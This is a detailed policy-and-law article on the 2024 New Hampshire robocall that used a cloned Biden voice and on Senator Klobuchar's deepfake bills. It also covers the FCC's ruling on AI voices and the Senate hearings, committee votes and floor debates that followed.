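# Amy Klobuchar's response to the 2024 New Hampshire Biden deepfake robocall

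## The robocall and the bill Klobuchar had already introduced

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state got an automated phone call in which President Joe Biden seemed to tell them not to vote. The voice was a clone, synthetic speech that AI software makes to sound like a particular person. Authorities thought the call might be the first known attempt to use AI to interfere with a US election, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate committee that oversees federal elections, used the call to argue for bills against deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio, images or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. She had introduced one of those bills four months earlier.

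The message began by complaining that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in their primary, and dismissed this with a favorite Biden phrase, "What a bunch of malarkey." It then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Voters had no need to save their vote, because voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office told residents this the next day in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024).

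Biden's name was not on the ballot. He had moved South Carolina to the front of the Democratic calendar and was not campaigning in New Hampshire, so his allies there were asking supporters to write in his name (Swenson and Weissert, 2024, *'What a bunch of malarkey'*). A write-in campaign depends on voters turning out and knowing what to do, and the call went to likely Democratic voters. Biden still won the primary by a wide margin.

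Estimates of how many calls went out vary. The range most often cited, 5,000 to 25,000, came from the call-monitoring service Nomorobo, and the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office repeated it in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The best-documented figure is 9,581, which one of the companies involved gave federal investigators under subpoena. Voters who later sued put the number at 13,235, which investigators have not verified.

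### How the call was made and sent

Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of campaign work behind him, commissioned the call. The most detailed account of what he did is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and broadcast services, fined him. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire gave a second account in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), drawing on the voters' complaint and facts the parties had agreed on.

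In November 2023, according to the court, Kramer asked his associate Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, whether he could make an AI recording of Biden's voice. Kramer wrote the script himself and told investigators he included "malarkey" because the catchphrase gets people's attention. He emailed it to Carpenter at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January. (The court dates the script to the 19th, but the FCC had the email.) Carpenter used text-to-speech software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150 the same day. In The Daily Beast's *Magician Says Dem Operative Hired Him to Make Fake Biden Robocall*, Carpenter said the work took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. He also said he believed Kramer worked for Biden's campaign and that the clone would spare the candidate a trip to a recording studio, according to an Associated Press report that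 CKOM carried.

Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, making the calls appear to come from someone else's number. He wanted a number with New Hampshire's 603 area code because people are more likely to answer a local call. He found Kathy Sullivan's cellphone number in federal campaign filings. Sullivan was a former chair of the state Democratic Party and treasurer of the political committee behind the Biden write-in effort, so anyone who checked the number would have found a real Biden ally.

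On Friday 19 January, Kramer placed an ordinary commercial order with Voice Broadcasting, a Texas robocall firm, for a Sunday night run in the "25k" range. On Saturday he sent the recording and a list of voters, and told the firm to play the message to both live listeners and answering machines. On Sunday he supplied Sullivan's number. With his agreement, Voice Broadcasting added a closing line in a different voice, telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. The court thought this strongly implied that the firm knew what the message contained, but Kramer has said the company had no idea what he was doing.

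Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, an affiliate under common ownership. Life passed thousands of them to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the public phone network. To guard against spoofing, US carriers are supposed to attach a digital signature showing other networks whether a caller has the right to use the number displayed. The FCC found that Lingo gave these spoofed calls an "A-level" attestation, the highest grade, without having established any link between its customer and Sullivan's number.

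Sullivan's phone started ringing at about 6:17 p.m. By eight o'clock, while she was out to dinner, she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know. One woman told her that President Biden had called, and the woman asked to be taken off the list. The last robocall had already gone out at 7:12.

The cloned voice could pass for Biden's at first, though Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, judged it a relatively low-quality fake. Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who got the call, told Swenson and Weissert that she recognized Biden's voice at once but realized the call was a scam because the words made no sense. She at first assumed that someone had taken his real remarks out of context.

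### Kramer's motive

Kramer stayed silent for a month. On 23 February Carpenter told his story to NBC News, and two days later Kramer admitted he had commissioned the call, according to Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024). He said he had wanted to send a wake-up call about AI, not to affect the primary. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reports that he was frustrated by the slow pace of regulation and had made a New Year's resolution to deal with the matter himself. He said he had spent about $500 and generated $5 million worth of media coverage. In NBC's interview, archived in the AI Incident Database, he called the scheme civil disobedience and compared himself to Paul Revere.

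Parts of the record cast doubt on this explanation. Kramer had asked about cloning Biden's voice in November, before any New Year's resolution. When the story broke, he texted Carpenter a link to an article with the message "shhhhhhh" and told him that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Carpenter also said Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Kramer says he meant to speak up after the South Carolina primary, but Carpenter went public first. That is possible, and a stunt like this needs some secrecy to work. But the calls he describes as a demonstration told thousands of people not to vote, and the FCC concluded that he intended to deceive them.

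Kramer also had a client in the race, Representative Dean Phillips of Minnesota, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. Phillips had hired Kramer to collect the signatures needed to get on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and had paid him more than $250,000. No evidence has emerged that Phillips knew about the call. Kramer said he acted alone, and the campaign denounced him (Gans, 2024, *Dean Phillips campaign denounces ex-consultant's alleged involvement in fake Biden robocall*).

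### The deepfake ban

Klobuchar introduced S. 2770, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), on 12 September 2023, before the robocall. Her cosponsors were the Republicans Josh Hawley of Missouri and Susan Collins of Maine and the Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware. Congress never passed the bill. The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, referred to fake depictions of candidates in political ads, but the bill's deepfake ban covers much more than ads.

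The bill would apply to any "person, political committee, or other entity," including private citizens. It would prohibit knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio, images or video. The media must either depict a candidate for federal office or form part of "federal election activity," which in existing law means public communications that promote or attack such a candidate. The bill would not cover making a fake or selling the software. Kramer would have been exposed to liability, while Carpenter, who produced the audio and handed it over, would have had a fair argument that he did not distribute it.

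The bill counts media as deceptive if they meet two tests. First, AI must have produced them, by altering real material or generating something new, and they must appear authentic. Second, a reasonable person who considers the channel in which the media appear would have to believe that somebody said or did something they did not, or get a "fundamentally different understanding" from the one the unaltered original gives. The Biden call easily meets both tests. Harder cases would depend on the meaning of "materially," which the bill does not define.

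The distributor must also have intended to influence an election or solicit funds. Kramer would probably have cited his claimed motive in his defense, but a message telling people not to vote is hard to describe as anything but an attempt to influence an election.

The bill makes three exceptions. Broadcasters and streaming services may show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question. Newspapers, magazines and online publications may publish one if they state clearly that it does not accurately represent the candidate. Satire and parody are exempt altogether.

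Only the candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the material, or who is its subject, may sue under the ban. The candidate can ask a court to stop the distribution, in a case that takes priority over others, and can claim damages and legal fees. The candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. In New Hampshire, only Biden could have sued, not the voters who got the call or Sullivan. A court order would have come too late to stop the calls, which lasted about an hour.

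### The hearing of September 2023

On 27 September, two weeks after introducing the bill, Klobuchar chaired the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's hearing *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). She listed fakes already in circulation, including a video of Senator Elizabeth Warren seeming to say that Republicans should not be allowed to vote, which had drawn nearly 200,000 viewers in a week. She also warned that new services could produce recordings that sound like "say, President Biden." She proposed a ban on the worst fakes, disclaimers on other ads that use AI, and clear authority for the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

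Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon raised a scenario even closer to the robocall, which came four months later. He asked whether it would break election law if voters got a call that sounded like Barack Obama telling them to vote on Wednesday. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, called the question tough and said the call would arguably be illegal, if not under election law then as fraud. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, said the existing federal rule against posing as another candidate applies only to candidates and their campaigns, and he wanted Congress to extend it to everyone. The existing rule doesn't cover a consultant acting on his own, as Kramer says he was.

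The main objection came from Ari Cohn, a First Amendment lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, in *Testimony of Ari Cohn* (2023). Speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. A law that restricts political speech for its content must therefore survive strict scrutiny, which means the government has to show that the law is necessary to serve a compelling interest, that it is narrowly drawn, and that no less restrictive means would work.

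Cohn thought the deepfake ban failed at nearly every step. He argued that deepfakes had played no meaningful part in the 2020 election, so the need for a ban was conjecture. The ban was too broad, he said, because it covered a clip sent to a few friends, applied at any time of year, and could catch an altered clip whose overall message was true. It was also too narrow because it ignored deceptive editing done without AI, such as when Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign cut a speech by Obama to make him seem to belittle business owners. Cohn also argued that people could still answer political lies with more speech, the usual remedy.

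Potter answered that Romney's ad at least used words Obama had spoken. He considered inventing a candidate's words a different act, and said nobody has a First Amendment right to defraud voters. Klobuchar likewise cited the Supreme Court's position that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Cohn replied that fraud law generally requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered harm, and that the bill requires neither reliance nor harm.

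Cohn's one large concession was that government may punish lies about how, when and where to vote. He wrote that courts had upheld cases over posts that told people they could vote by text message and over robocalls that frightened Black voters away from voting by mail, and that existing laws already cover such lies, whether or not AI is involved. The New Hampshire call falls largely within this concession, since "Save your vote" is such a lie. On 6 February 2024 the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office ordered Life Corporation to stop violating a voter suppression statute that applies to deception, whatever the technology. The call was therefore the real case that Cohn had said was missing, and it also supported his point that older law could reach it. His reliance on more speech looks weaker, because he allowed that there may be too little time to answer a falsehood just before an election,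 and this one came two days before.

The committee's May 2024 substitute for the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024), addressed one of the critics' objections by dropping a clause that made any violation "defamation per se," meaning that a court would presume harm to the candidate's reputation. Cohn had called the result absurd because it would cover even a flattering fake, and Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University, had warned that it would scare campaign lawyers away from lawful ads. The substitute also reworded the definition of AI and replaced "with the intent to" influence an election with "for the purpose of" influencing one. The ban still applied year-round, to audiences of any size, and only to fakes made with AI.

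## Klobuchar's first statements and the FCC's ruling on AI voices, January to March 2024

Klobuchar responded to the robocall by pointing to her existing bill. In a January interview, she said that Congress could not wait a year to act and that the bill's deepfake ban would cover the call. CBS News' *Senators push federal commission to help defend voters from artificial intelligence disinformation* also describes the bill as covering it. The bill's text supports that reading, but it is much less clear that a lawsuit under the ban would have helped anyone in New Hampshire much.

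### Applying the deepfake ban to the call

The bill's ban protects any "candidate for Federal office," whether or not the candidate is on the ballot in the state where a fake circulates. It would therefore cover Biden, who was running for reelection nationally but was not on the New Hampshire ballot.

The audio also qualifies as "inauthentic" under the U.S. Senate text, since Carpenter's software generated it from a typed script. It still qualifies even though Voice Broadcasting added a closing line in another voice.

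The test for deception is whether a reasonable listener would think Biden had said the words, even if the call didn't persuade them to stay home. Gail Huntley at first thought the voice was Biden's but wasn't persuaded. The clone had flaws, but a phone line hides many of them, and the displayed number would have seemed to confirm that the call was genuine.

Kramer could have contested only one element, the intent to influence an election. The script, the date of the calls and a target list of likely Democratic voters would have given Biden a strong case, even under the bill's high standard of proof.

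The bill would have applied to Kramer, who ordered the calls, but probably not to the companies that delivered them, because it bans only knowing distribution. Voice Broadcasting could have cited Kramer's statement that it was unaware of his plans, and a carrier such as Lingo transmits huge numbers of calls without listening to them.

Under the ban, only Biden could have sued, not the voters Kramer tried to mislead. Voters could presumably have complained to the FEC, because the bill would have added the ban to the main federal campaign finance statute. Biden would have had trouble suing at first, because nobody publicly identified Kramer for a month.

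### The letter to the Election Assistance Commission

On 30 January, a week after the primary, Klobuchar and Collins wrote to the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps state and local officials run elections. Klobuchar and Collins (2024) cited the New Hampshire calls and said AI was being used against candidates and voters of both parties, including through deepfakes that showed Republican presidential candidates saying things they had never said. The commission had issued some initial guidance the previous August. The senators asked it to provide "comprehensive guidance" on defending against AI-generated disinformation and to do more to make sure officials knew what help was available.

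Guidance would not have stopped Kramer, but it could help an election office correct a false message quickly, as New Hampshire's attorney general did the day after the calls.

In mid-February the commission voted unanimously to let election officials spend federal funds on countering AI disinformation, according to Tomic (2024), in *Susan Collins, Amy Klobuchar Celebrate Approval of Federal Funds*. The vote followed the letter, but Tomic does not say that the letter caused it, and the vote did not provide the guidance the senators had requested. In March Klobuchar and Collins introduced a bill that would require the commission to write voluntary guidelines on the use and risks of AI, according to her office's announcement, *Klobuchar, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines for Election Offices*.

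### What the FCC decided

The FCC could move faster than Congress because it already had a law it could apply, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The TCPA restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice." A caller needs the "prior express consent" of the person called, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. One clause covers home phone lines and another covers cellphones, emergency lines and certain other numbers. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice," and it almost certainly was not considering voice cloning in 1991.

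The commission settled the point in a declaratory ruling, which formally states how an agency interprets an existing law and does not create a new rule. The commissioners unanimously adopted the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC 24-17), on 2 February 2024 and released it on 8 February, effective immediately.

The FCC's main argument was that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. It noted that a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice in much the same way in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023). *Trim* is weak support, however, because the case was about text messages and the court did not have to decide anything about cloned speech. The FCC added that when AI plays a recorded message, the call is also "using" a prerecorded voice.

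The FCC also addressed two possible ways around the law. The first was software that holds a conversation and so might pass for a live agent. In 2020 the FCC had ruled that a call made with recorded clips counts as prerecorded even if a human operator chooses which clip to play. It now applied the same reasoning to AI, and said the law has no exception for technology presented as equivalent to a live agent. The second was harmless calls. The FCC accepted that some AI calls deceive nobody, but Congress had found in 1991 that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message," so the person called gets to decide whether to take them.

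No one who commented on the question opposed this reading, which suggests how little the ruling changed for a call like Kramer's. His message was a recording, so it would have counted as a "prerecorded voice" even if he had hired a human impressionist to read the script. The FCC had already used the TCPA to fine Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman about $5.1 million over the 2020 calls that tried to scare Black voters away from voting by mail, and that case did not depend on AI. The ruling matters more for AI that composes its speech during the call, because there may be no recording and the TCPA would then apply only if the voice counts as "artificial."

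The ruling's most prominent supporters were state attorneys general, 26 of whom had urged the FCC to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. In announcing the decision, the FCC (2024) explained that states could already pursue the fraud or other harm a call was meant to cause, and could now also act against the use of the AI voice itself. Individuals and organizations can also sue robocallers under the TCPA, so this 1991 law gave the New Hampshire voters a federal claim that Klobuchar's bill would not have given them.

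### Who prompted the ruling

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, before the New Hampshire calls sped up its work, and said then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the TCPA. The attorneys general filed their comments on 16 January 2024, five days before the calls. After the calls, the agency sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated them, and Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel proposed the ruling about a week before its release, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), thought she was "seemingly" responding to both the New Hampshire incident and the attorneys general.

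Klobuchar had a smaller part in the ruling. In November 2023 she and Collins asked the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to keep working against voice-cloning scams. Her office mentioned this request when the ruling came out, but did not say that it had led to the ruling. FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks mentioned the senators' bill to ban deepfakes of federal candidates. He called such legislation critical work and said that agencies should use their existing powers in the meantime.

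### Legal with consent

Robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if callers follow the same rules as for other artificial or prerecorded voices, as the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC headed its news release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal," which is wrong as a general statement.

Advertising and telemarketing calls require written consent. A political call that sells nothing generally requires consent if it goes to a cellphone, but the consent need not be written. Unsolicited automated political calls to landlines are already allowed (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*), so a campaign can use an AI voice in calls to landlines without consent. Every artificial or prerecorded message must still begin by clearly identifying who is responsible for the call.

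Kramer's message broke that last rule regardless of the kind of phone it reached, because it presented Biden as the caller and never named Kramer. The FCC later fined Kramer under a separate law against deceptive caller ID spoofing.

### "More needs to be done"

Klobuchar called the FCC's ruling "a big step toward protecting Americans and holding scammers accountable," and added that "more needs to be done." She said she was still pushing to pass the deepfake ban. Her office said the bill would build on the ruling by more broadly prohibiting deceptive AI-generated audio, images and video of candidates.

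She repeated the point on 7 March, after Biden's State of the Union address, in an interview with the reporter Matt Laslo. He asked whether the recent move by the "FEC" on deepfakes would solve the problem. He probably meant the FCC, which had ruled on AI voices in February. Starks noted at the time that the FEC had only asked for comments on deceptive AI in campaign ads. "Well, that's very helpful, but we should still pass the bill," Klobuchar replied, according to *After State of Union, Klobuchar praises FEC deepfake clampdown* (Laslo, 2024). She described two levels of regulation, a ban on deepfakes and labels for what she called "the next grade down of AI." She also said she was waiting for a bipartisan AI framework from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

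The TCPA does leave the gap she had in mind, because it regulates how callers may contact people and doesn't cover social media videos or television ads. CBS News cites an ad from the same election in which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used AI-generated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci. The FCC's ruling could not have covered that ad, but the deepfake ban might have. The TCPA's consent rule also applies regardless of whether a message is true, so an AI-voiced call giving accurate polling hours can violate it if recipients haven't agreed to be called, and a false message doesn't violate it if they have.

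The table compares the TCPA's consent rule, as the FCC reads it, with the deepfake ban, which has gaps of its own.

| Situation | TCPA consent rule | Deepfake ban (S. 2770) |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned candidate tells people not to vote, in calls to cellphones without consent | Violation | Violation |
| The same message goes to people who agreed to such calls | No violation | Violation |
| A generic AI voice gives correct voting hours, in calls to cellphones without consent | Violation | No violation |
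| A human impressionist records the fake message, and it goes to cellphones without consent | Violation | No violation |
| A deceptive AI video of a candidate appears online, posted to sway an election | No violation | Violation |

The New Hampshire call, at least where it reached cellphones, belongs in the first row, where the two overlap. Klobuchar was right that federal law did not cover other deepfakes, but the robocall was a poor example of that gap.

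### The ruling's standing since 2024

On 20 June 2025, the Supreme Court reduced the weight of rulings like this one in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over faxes and an earlier FCC interpretation of the TCPA. The Hobbs Act lets only appeals courts directly review the validity of FCC orders. Seven federal appeals courts had concluded that trial judges must therefore follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). The First Circuit, which covers New Hampshire, was not among them.

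The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a trial court should interpret the statute for itself while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view, as Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts* reports. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that parties who pass up an early chance to challenge an order should not be able to contest it in a later enforcement case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which litigates for free-market causes, says the decision applies to private TCPA suits and civil enforcement actions.

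A defendant can now ask a trial judge to decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial," even though the FCC has said it is. The argument would be hard to win, because the ordinary meaning of the word favors the FCC and a recorded clone is a prerecorded voice anyway. Conversational AI leaves more room for dispute because it doesn't use a recording, so the case would depend entirely on the word "artificial," which is undefined.

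The FCC has kept to its reading of the law. In August 2024 it proposed also requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, both when they ask for consent and during the call, The Verge reported. The FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), prepared for its meeting of 30 September 2026, would loosen the rules on how people withdraw consent, but it still counts calls with an artificial voice as robocalls that need consent.

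On 31 August 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that spends heavily on elections, asked the FCC for a waiver that would let political callers use artificial voices, including AI ones, in calls to cellphones without the recipients' consent. Under the proposal, recipients could opt out and would get no more than three calls in 30 days. The group's president, David McIntosh, said it wanted political speech treated like calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). The group also argued that the waiver would bring cellphone rules closer to those for landlines.

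Anna Gomez, who had voted for the 2024 ruling and was now the only Democrat on the commission, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Swenson that the waiver could weaken a major deterrent, even though some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply.

The waiver would let political callers use an AI voice in calls to cellphones without permission, but the ruling that an AI voice is an artificial voice would stand. A call like Kramer's would no longer violate the consent rule, though the rules on spoofing, identification and voter suppression would still apply. When the comment period closed on 19 October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the petition, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment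 Period Closes* (2026).

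## The case in a hearing, a committee vote and on the Senate floor, April 2024 to 2026

Klobuchar had been citing the New Hampshire call for more than two months before she heard it. On 16 April 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, played the recording at the start of a hearing on election deepfakes. "I hadn't actually heard it myself," said Klobuchar, a member of the subcommittee, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025). She found it "just impossible to tell that that's not Joe Biden."

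Like Hany Farid, Ben Colman was less impressed by the recording. Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, called it "arguably medium-level" at the same hearing.

### What New Hampshire's secretary of state said

David Scanlan, New Hampshire's Republican secretary of state, had run the primary that the call targeted. Reporters began phoning him about it on a Sunday, and he conferred with the attorney general's office the next morning. The national press was already in the state and short of news, so officials could quickly tell voters to ignore the message. Scanlan testified that turnout then broke records in both primaries, though for the Democrats he seemed to mean a record for a year when a sitting president is seeking a second term. He said the call "did not seem to have an impact on that election."

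Blumenthal objected that nobody could know how the vote would have gone without the calls, and Scanlan agreed. Record turnout makes a large effect unlikely, but if Kramer's calls had kept a few hundred recipients from voting, the statewide total would not have shown it.

Scanlan also called the recording "kind of primitive" and said a human impressionist could have done the same job. He worried about how easily someone with little AI experience had made it, and about what such a person could do with video. He wanted the federal government to have a role because he expected fakes in national elections to come from national or foreign sources, but he thought state law enforcement should keep handling local incidents. When Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island asked where the criminal law had gaps, Scanlan said it would probably take New Hampshire's own prosecution to find out.

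This supported Klobuchar's case for federal action, but it was much less useful as evidence of harm. Blumenthal made a better argument from the same facts. He said that a fake of Biden gets national attention and a quick correction, while a fake of a city council candidate may get neither, especially where the local newspaper has closed. Scanlan's account of the press in New Hampshire supports this. But Klobuchar's deepfake ban would not help the council candidate, because it protects only candidates for federal office.

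### Klobuchar's questions

Klobuchar spent most of her time arguing that labels were not enough for the worst fakes. She asked Colman to explain why, calling the question "softball." He agreed with her but talked mostly about where the technology was heading. He said the robocall was one recording sent to many people, while the next fakes would be live and made for one listener, such as a call telling an election official that a precinct had moved. Klobuchar herself argued that people may not notice labels and that platforms would find it easier to remove a fake if they could point to a federal law. Her argument is a reasonable one for banning deceptive videos, but it fits robocalls less well because platforms have nothing to take down.

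Klobuchar asked Scanlan what federal help he wanted besides stronger laws. He recommended teaching voters how elections work and what safeguards protect them. She agreed that education could help, and said people in the Baltic states had learned to see through some Russian disinformation. But she did not want to rely on education alone. She also praised New Hampshire's Republican officials for taking the "egregious breach" seriously, and joked that whoever was behind it should have hired a mime instead of a magician.

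One of her examples came after the killing of two police officers and a paramedic in Burnsville, Minnesota, when somebody added "Defund the Police" signs to a 2022 photograph of a rally that showed Klobuchar in the background. The picture spread widely, and she said it took about a day to get it all down. She pointed out twice that it was not made with AI, which means her bill's deepfake ban would not have covered it.

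### The three bills in committee

Klobuchar told the hearing that she wanted "a really strong vote" from the Rules Committee, which she chaired, so that the full Senate would act quickly. The committee held its markup on 15 May, when members could amend the bills and vote on sending them to the floor. Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* reports that she gave two "chilling" examples: the DeSantis campaign's fake images of Trump hugging Fauci, and the Biden robocall.

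The first of the three bills was the revised deepfake ban. The second was S. 3875, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which Klobuchar had introduced in March with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski. This disclaimer bill would require a clear and conspicuous notice on political ads "substantially generated" by AI. According to the law firm Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee*, it would cover ads that urge people to vote for or against a candidate or that ask for campaign money, and any ad that mentions a candidate in the period from 120 days before the primary until the general election. It would exempt minor edits such as cropping or color correction. Each violation could cost up to $50,000.

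A disclaimer rule works only on advertisers who intend to obey it. Kramer was very unlikely to disclose that the voice was artificial, so the bill would at most have added a penalty after the calls went out.

Klobuchar and Collins had introduced the third bill, S. 3897, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, in March. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, would help the Election Assistance Commission write guidelines on cybersecurity, the use of AI in running elections, and the effect of AI on both accurate election information and disinformation. The committee added a requirement for a report on AI's role in the 2024 election.

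The election offices bill passed 11–0. The other two passed 9–2, and accounts differ on whether any Republican voted for the deepfake ban. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) reports that the ban had Republican support, while Roll Call describes both votes as party-line. The committee had nine Democrats and eight Republicans, according to the roster in its *Review of Legislative Activity During the 118th Congress* (2025), and MeriTalk, a technology news site, reported that six Republicans were absent. The eleven votes therefore came from all nine Democrats and two Republicans, which supports Roll Call's account.

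The 9–2 margin also overstates the committee's support for the bills. Absent senators can record a position by proxy, but under the committee's rules only the votes of members in the room decide whether a bill goes to the floor. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, then the Republican leader, and Ted Cruz of Texas opposed the two bills by proxy, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. If the other four absent Republicans also opposed them, the committee was split 9–8.

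Klobuchar had also been waiting for Schumer's bipartisan AI framework, which came out the same day. The framework encouraged watermarks on AI-generated election content but, as MeriTalk noted, did not endorse a specific election bill.

### What the Republicans objected to

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, supported the election offices bill and opposed the other two. She called them "over-inclusive" and said they would affect speech well beyond deepfakes. According to Feiner, who covered the markup for The Verge, Fischer said the deepfake ban would restrict unpaid political speech, which she considered unprecedented in 50 years of federal campaign finance law. She also wanted to leave the matter to the states. She argued that campaigns could already use state law to get fraudulent or defamatory ads removed, perhaps faster than under the bills. Klobuchar answered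 that the deepfake ban would apply only to federal races and leave state laws alone.

McConnell submitted a statement, *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech* (2024). He thought senators would disagree about which of a dozen political ads were intentionally misleading, and he did not want to give politicians another way to remove speech they disliked. He also objected that the disclaimer bill would regulate an ad's content, while existing disclaimers tell voters who paid for or endorsed the ad.

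The objection about unpaid speech has merit, but Kramer paid for his calls. A ban covering only paid messages would have answered the objection and still applied to him, though it would have missed many of the online videos that Klobuchar also wanted to stop.

McConnell's preferred remedy would not have stopped the New Hampshire robocalls. He pointed out that candidates already challenge false ads and get broadcasters to pull them, and said the same system could easily handle deepfakes. A broadcaster may run an ad for weeks, but Kramer's calls ended before anyone could have pulled them or obtained a court order under Klobuchar's bill.

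### Two requests on the Senate floor

On 31 July 2024, less than 100 days before the general election, Klobuchar tried to pass two of the bills by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless any senator objects.

Klobuchar began with the deepfake ban. She said that 18 states had passed laws on AI in elections, and listed supporters that included OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 40 national security experts and current and former officials. Fischer objected, saying the bill recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic elections bill, and was too broad because it would prohibit political ads containing AI-generated material, even material made with common editing programs. She also said its "vague terms" would "inevitably chill" protected speech, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024).

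Fischer overstated the bill's reach, since it would cover an ad edited with AI only if the ad would also mislead a reasonable person. Her complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the bill doesn't define "materially."

Klobuchar replied that Hawley was the bill's lead Republican and would never support anything radical or overbroad. She cited a fake Biden call in New Hampshire that "people believed was him calling on people not to vote," and noted that a Republican attorney general was investigating. She called this "just the beginning" because the general election campaign had not yet started. She also said lawyers from both parties had helped draft the bill narrowly enough to satisfy the Constitution.

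Hawley's support is evidence that the bill was not partisan, but it does not show how broad the text is. The New Hampshire investigation arguably supported Fischer's statement in May that states could deal with such cases. The bill's exceptions narrow it, but it applies all year, while Minnesota's ban, which Klobuchar praised in the same speech, applies only in the 90 days before an election.

Her second request was for the disclaimer bill. Her main example was a video Elon Musk had just posted on X, which used a clone of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice to make her appear to say things she never said. Klobuchar accepted that the video was parody and that the deepfake ban would not cover it, but said people who watched only a few seconds might think it was real. She added that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws and that Florida, under DeSantis, had passed one for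 AI in political ads.

Fischer objected again. She said the bill resembled two earlier proposals, the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, which had failed because they put new federal burdens on speech. Klobuchar hoped they could at least agree on disclaimers in the fall, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024). They reached no agreement, and the Senate passed none of the three bills before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, not even the election offices bill that the committee had backed unanimously.

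### "Wasn't actually created by AI"

Klobuchar returned to the floor on 24 September 2024 and wrongly said that the robocall, the case that first brought the problem to national attention, "wasn't actually created by AI." She said the voice was that of "a magician who pretended that he was President Biden," according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence*. Carpenter, the magician, had used voice-cloning software, as Blumenthal had pointed out at the April hearing.

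It looks like an honest slip, and her point that such tricks become more dangerous "in the hands of AI" was sensible. But the mistake matters because her bill covers only fakes made with AI. If Carpenter had imitated Biden without AI, the ban would not have applied to the call, and her best-known example would have supported a different law.

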